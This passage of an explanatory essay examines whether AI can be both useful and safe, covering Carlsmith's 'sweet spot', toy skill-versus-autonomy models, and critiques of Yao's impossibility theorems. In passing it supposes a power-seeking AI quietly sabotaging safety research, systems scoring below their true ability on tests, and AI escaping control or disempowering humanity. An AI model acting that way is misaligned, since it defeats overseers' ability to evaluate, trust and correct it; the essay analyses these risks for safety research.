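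Because the definition includes countermeasures, people can widen the gap without changing the AI. AI systems could help by checking software for flaws, watching for AI systems that have escaped control, or developing cheap tests for new diseases. Carlsmith suggests that AI could formally verify enough code to raise the general level of computer security. This partly answers the supplement's challenge about an AI that only outputs proofs. Verified software wouldn't stop another developer from building a dangerous system, but would make it harder for that system to break into other computers.

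Carlsmith doesn't claim that the sweet spot exists. Systems capable enough to help might already be able to disempower humanity, or AI might improve so fast that developers spend hardly any time in the sweet spot. Developers might also fail to get useful work out of a capable system. People can't always recognise good alignment research, and a power-seeking system might do other work well while quietly sabotaging safety research. The size of the sweet spot may also depend on the task, since helping countries negotiate an agreement could take less capability than alignment research.

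Carlsmith's diagrams treat capability as a single quantity. If that were accurate, the claim would be true exactly when systems become dangerous no later than they become useful. One critic accepts this simplification for a toy model but points out that how safely a company can use an AI depends on much more than capability, including how well its staff work together. Limits also differ between companies, and humanity's survival depends on every company. A careful company whose AI is both useful and safe doesn't protect anyone from a competitor whose AI is too capable for that competitor to use safely.

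Carlsmith calls the region beyond the sweet spot the "spicy zone", where AI systems could disempower humanity and people rely on them not to. If the coupling premise is true, every system that is useful enough is in this zone, and using one safely would depend on its motives.

### Possible, reachable, recognisable and stable

Even if a useful and harmless profile is possible, training may not produce it. Suppose that autonomy is always 0.3 below skill, and that each new generation of AI adds 0.15 to both. A system with a skill of 0.68 and an autonomy of 0.38 is not quite useful. Its successor, with 0.83 and 0.53, is useful and dangerous, so developers have skipped the range where a system is useful and harmless. If each generation had added only 0.05, the successor would have had a skill of 0.73 and an autonomy of 0.43, making it useful but not dangerous.

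Some researchers propose that instead of taking smaller steps, developers should speed up the abilities that safety research needs most, such as philosophical reasoning, relative to more dangerous ones. Opponents argue that the same weaknesses, including poor judgment and unreliability on questions that have no answer key, hold back both safety research and general AI research. They point out that training on logic problems has improved models' results on unrelated maths tests. Asking models to "think step by step" began as a simple way to get better answers, and it helped lead to today's reasoning models.

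The opponents also point out a tension in the case for such work. Its supporters say that gains are easy because AI companies have neglected these abilities. But when asked whether the gains would speed up AI in general, supporters sometimes answer that companies have already found all the easy improvements. Both claims can be true only if these abilities hardly overlap with general ones. This is a serious objection to the proposal, but an overlap doesn't close the gap between skill and autonomy unless it is nearly complete. In the toy model, a technique that adds 0.1 to skill and 0.05 to autonomy still leaves autonomy further behind.

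Developers would also have to recognise the right profile. Suppose their tests measure autonomy to within 0.1. If a system scores 0.4, its true autonomy could be from 0.3 to 0.5, so it might be dangerous. A score of 0.2 would rule this out. Real tests are less reassuring because a system may score below its true ability, which is the basic weakness of inability arguments.

Finally, the profile has to be stable. A system at (0.7, 0.4) becomes dangerous if someone adds tools or software that raise its autonomy by 0.1, even without retraining. Competition also threatens stability, because a company with a useful system may use it to build a more capable one. Carlsmith's strategy therefore requires people to stay in the sweet spot for as long as possible. He agrees with critics that promises to race ahead and brake at the last second deserve scepticism.

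Defenders of the coupling premise often argue that developers could race past any capability profile that is both useful enough and safe. That danger is a strong practical reason not to rely on such a profile, but it doesn't show that none exists. A proof of impossibility would apply even to a developer with unlimited time and perfect tests, and nobody has such a proof.

### An argument from the limits of control

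A broader argument is that general AI can't stay safe in the long run, whatever its goals. Here, "general AI" means learning machinery that can maintain and replace all its own parts without human help, and "safe" means that the chance of it eventually wiping out humanity stays below some acceptable limit.

To stay safe, the machinery would have to detect the effects of its actions, model the world, simulate what will happen next, compare the result with some standard and correct any errors. Sensors miss things, and small errors can grow in chaotic systems, so the machinery can never control all its effects. Meanwhile, the parts that happen to create good conditions for their own survival and replacement become more common. These conditions suit hardware better than people. Electronics can work at temperatures and pressures that would kill a human, and making chips requires temperatures above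 1,400 °C. The conclusion is that the machinery will gradually make the Earth uninhabitable, by one estimate in less than 500 years.

No part of this argument is a formal proof. Its best-supported step is that control is always incomplete, but a thermostat can keep a room at 20 °C without tracking every molecule of air. The argument depends on safety needing more control than the machinery can have, and it doesn't measure either amount. Critics also say that an AI that cared about people would foresee the drift towards conditions that suit hardware and prevent it. Supporters answer that the limits on control make this impossible, but those limits only rule out controlling everything, and the AI would have to control only the effects that threaten people.

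Near-certain extinction in the long run also does not imply a date. A constant risk of one in 10,000 per year makes extinction almost certain over 100,000 years, but adds up to only about 5 per cent over 500 years. The 500-year figure is a separate estimate of how quickly selection would work.

Some supporters try to formalize the argument using the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's proof that no general method can determine whether a program has a simpler equivalent. They claim that most programs can't be simplified, and infer that no system can predict the world faster than the world unfolds. But as one critic observed, adding a useless line to a program makes a longer one that does the same thing, so many programs can be simplified. Even the shortest possible program can be easy to predict, such as one that writes 0, 1, 0, 1 forever.

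### Yao's measure-zero theorem

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) presents five "pillars of impossibility" meant to show mathematically that safe, highly capable AI cannot be achieved. One is that robustly safe networks have measure zero among all possible settings of a network's weights. The proof of this theorem is wrong, and even if the theorem were true, measure zero would not mean that no such networks exist.

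The proof uses a safety margin $M(w)$, the distance from the inputs of a network with weights $w$ to the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. A network is robustly safe if $M(w) \ge \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a positive number chosen in advance. Yao assumes that some small change to the weights will usually reduce the margin, and concludes that there are unsafe networks arbitrarily close to every safe one. This follows if the margin is exactly $\varepsilon$. But Yao also assumes that the margin changes continuously with the weights, so if it is larger than $\varepsilon$, a small enough change leaves it above $\varepsilon$. All networks close enough to $w$ are therefore safe, and together they have positive measure.

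A very small network makes this concrete. Let its output be

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x + b) - 1,$$

where the input $x$ lies between 0 and 1 and training can adjust only $b$. Call the output unsafe if it is negative. That happens when $x$ is below $1 - b$, so for $b \ge 1$ the margin is $b - 1$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, every $b$ from 1.1 upwards gives a robustly safe network. Reducing $b$ always reduces the margin, as Yao's proof requires, yet safe networks fill an endless stretch of the number line.

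The proof would fail even if there were unsafe networks arbitrarily close to every safe one. There are fractions arbitrarily close to every irrational number, but a number chosen at random between 0 and 1 is irrational with probability 1.

Yao's own experiment also fits badly with the theorem. Of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies, 186 (0.372 per cent) had a probability of harm below 1 per cent. At that rate, a random search would find another after about 270 attempts on average. If such policies had measure zero, a random sample would almost certainly contain none, yet Yao treats the experiment as support for the measure-zero result.

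According to another theorem, training will almost never reach a safe network. The proof takes as an axiom that the set of perfectly safe networks is extremely thin, at least one dimension lower than a surface. Measure zero alone would not be enough, because a path can still hit a set with no volume, as an arrow can hit an ideal flat sheet. The theorem also assumes that training follows a typical path with no special relation to the target, but developers deliberately steer training towards behaviour they want, and the question at issue is whether they can steer it to safety.

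Yao's theorem is that checking a policy for perfect safety is hard in the worst case. The proof, which is sound in outline, turns logical formulas into policies, much as the proof about ReLU networks turned logic puzzles into networks.

Yao then claims that the difficulty extends to the error rates society would demand of powerful AI, such as one in a billion. But for inputs of $m$ bits, the proof covers only error rates below $2^{-m}$, the fraction of all possible inputs that a single input represents. At 100 bits this is less than one in $10^{30}$, so the theorem doesn't apply to a tolerance of one in a billion. By the rule of three, three billion random tests without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is within that tolerance, however long the inputs are. Running that many tests would take a lot of resources but isn't impossible, though passing them gives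 no protection against an attacker who chooses the inputs.

Yao also counts possible behaviours. With two-bit inputs and one-bit outputs there are 16 possible functions, and Yao assumes that only one of them is safe. For longer inputs, a single safe function is a tiny share of the total. The calculation is correct, but the conclusion that safe functions are rare depends on the assumption that only one is safe. If only one of the four inputs can lead to harm, and the output 0 avoids it, then eight of the 16 functions are safe. Even a tiny share wouldn't show that training can't find a safe function, since language models learn to write English sentences even though very few random strings of letters are English sentences.

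Another theorem states that for any list of alignment techniques, there is some policy that none of them can align. This is false as stated, because a technique that replaces every policy with a program that always refuses to act would align them all. Yao's proof constructs a policy that does the opposite of what each technique produces from a harmless policy, but it never shows that applying the techniques to the constructed policy gives an unsafe result. To rule out constant refusal, the theorem would have to require the aligned system to remain useful, and Yao doesn't include that condition.

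Yao calls the informal argument behind the theorems the Enumeration Paradox. People use machine learning because they can't write down every rule for behaving well in the real world. Teaching a network those rules would require examples that cover every case, but people would already have to know all the rules to produce those examples. This is a reasonable argument against expecting perfection from a finite set of examples. It doesn't show that networks can't learn to behave safely enough, since they can learn to recognise cats from examples that don't cover every possible picture.

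Yao ends with three options: limit what AI can do, accept some risk, or develop new kinds of systems that are safe by construction. The last option allows AI to be both useful and safe, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that safety-critical AI is a logical impossibility. Yao reports that formal verification of the main theorems in Lean, a proof-checking language, was in progress. A sound checker would not accept the step about margins above $\varepsilon$.

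### If nobody can solve alignment once and for all

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* takes a more moderate position than Yao, despite its sweeping title. It accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified goals under restricted conditions. By "not solvable" it means that nobody can give reliable guarantees for AI systems in open-ended use. The proved steps are other researchers' theorems, such as the undecidability and verification results discussed earlier, and the paper argues from these that general guarantees are impossible. It defends the use of worst-case results by arguing that a general guarantee must cover rare and difficult cases. That is fair for a guarantee about every system, but developers who can choose an easily verified design need a guarantee only for that design.

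The paper then argues that alignment would not be enough even if developers achieved it. Software that directs police to areas with more recorded crime can lead them to record still more crime there, which sends even more police. In a study of AI agents by De Marzo and colleagues (2026), pressure to conform pushed groups towards the opposite of each agent's default position. These examples show that acceptable parts can combine into an unacceptable whole, but not that they always do. The paper also concedes that none of its studies of interacting agents showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand.

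If the paper is right, "solving alignment" is a poor choice of purpose for the claim about capability profiles. If solving alignment means finding a permanent guarantee, and no such guarantee exists, then no profile is sufficient and the claim is trivially true. The debate makes sense only for a purpose that some system could achieve, such as substantially reducing the risk from the next generation of AI.

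### A prize for an impossibility proof

One proposal would offer $10 million for a proof that nobody can guarantee that AI will remain aligned as it becomes more intelligent. Its supporters compare such a proof to the Manhattan Project's calculation of whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If the answer had been yes, scientists would have had a decisive reason to stop. A proof about AI might likewise persuade governments to act. If nobody finds one, the prize money stays unspent, and the attempts may still teach researchers something about alignment.

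The main difficulty is deciding what the proof should show. The prize would have to go to a proof that no powerful AI system can be proved safe. A much weaker theorem, that no checker is right about every AI system, wouldn't be enough, since people need only one powerful system that they can prove safe. Even the stronger proof might not stop a company that was 99.9 per cent sure its system was safe.

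In a later attempt to define the problem, the question is whether some procedure can extract the complete criteria by which a general AI system will choose its actions, for all possible inputs. In one sense it trivially can, because the system's program and weights determine how it responds. If the procedure must instead work out everything people might want to know about every program's behaviour, Rice's theorem already rules it out. Neither answer settles whether people can understand one particular system well enough to use it safely.

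The claim that aligned superintelligence is impossible, and not merely unprovable, faces a possible counterexample. If a computer could simulate, at 10,000 times normal speed, some of the wisest and kindest people who have ever lived, and they stayed wise and kind, then an aligned superintelligence would be possible. Sceptics answer that such power could corrupt even good people, and that a simulation on a chip differs physically from a brain. So the example doesn't prove that aligned superintelligence is possible, but anyone who claims it is impossible has to explain why the example fails.

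Other critics doubt that a proof would change much. Nobody currently knows how to align a superintelligence, and these critics consider that reason enough not to build one, whether or not the problem has a solution. They also expect company executives to say that the proof's assumptions don't apply to their systems. There is a precedent in economics, where Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that supply and demand can balance in all markets at once, but only under very demanding conditions. Some people concluded that the theory was irrelevant to real markets, while others took it as a reason to trust those markets.

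Several people suggested that the prize reward a proof in either direction, and the proposal's author agreed. This would be a clear improvement, because researchers would have no financial reason to prefer one answer. Rewarding precise definitions would also help, because without them nobody could judge whether a proof deserved the money.
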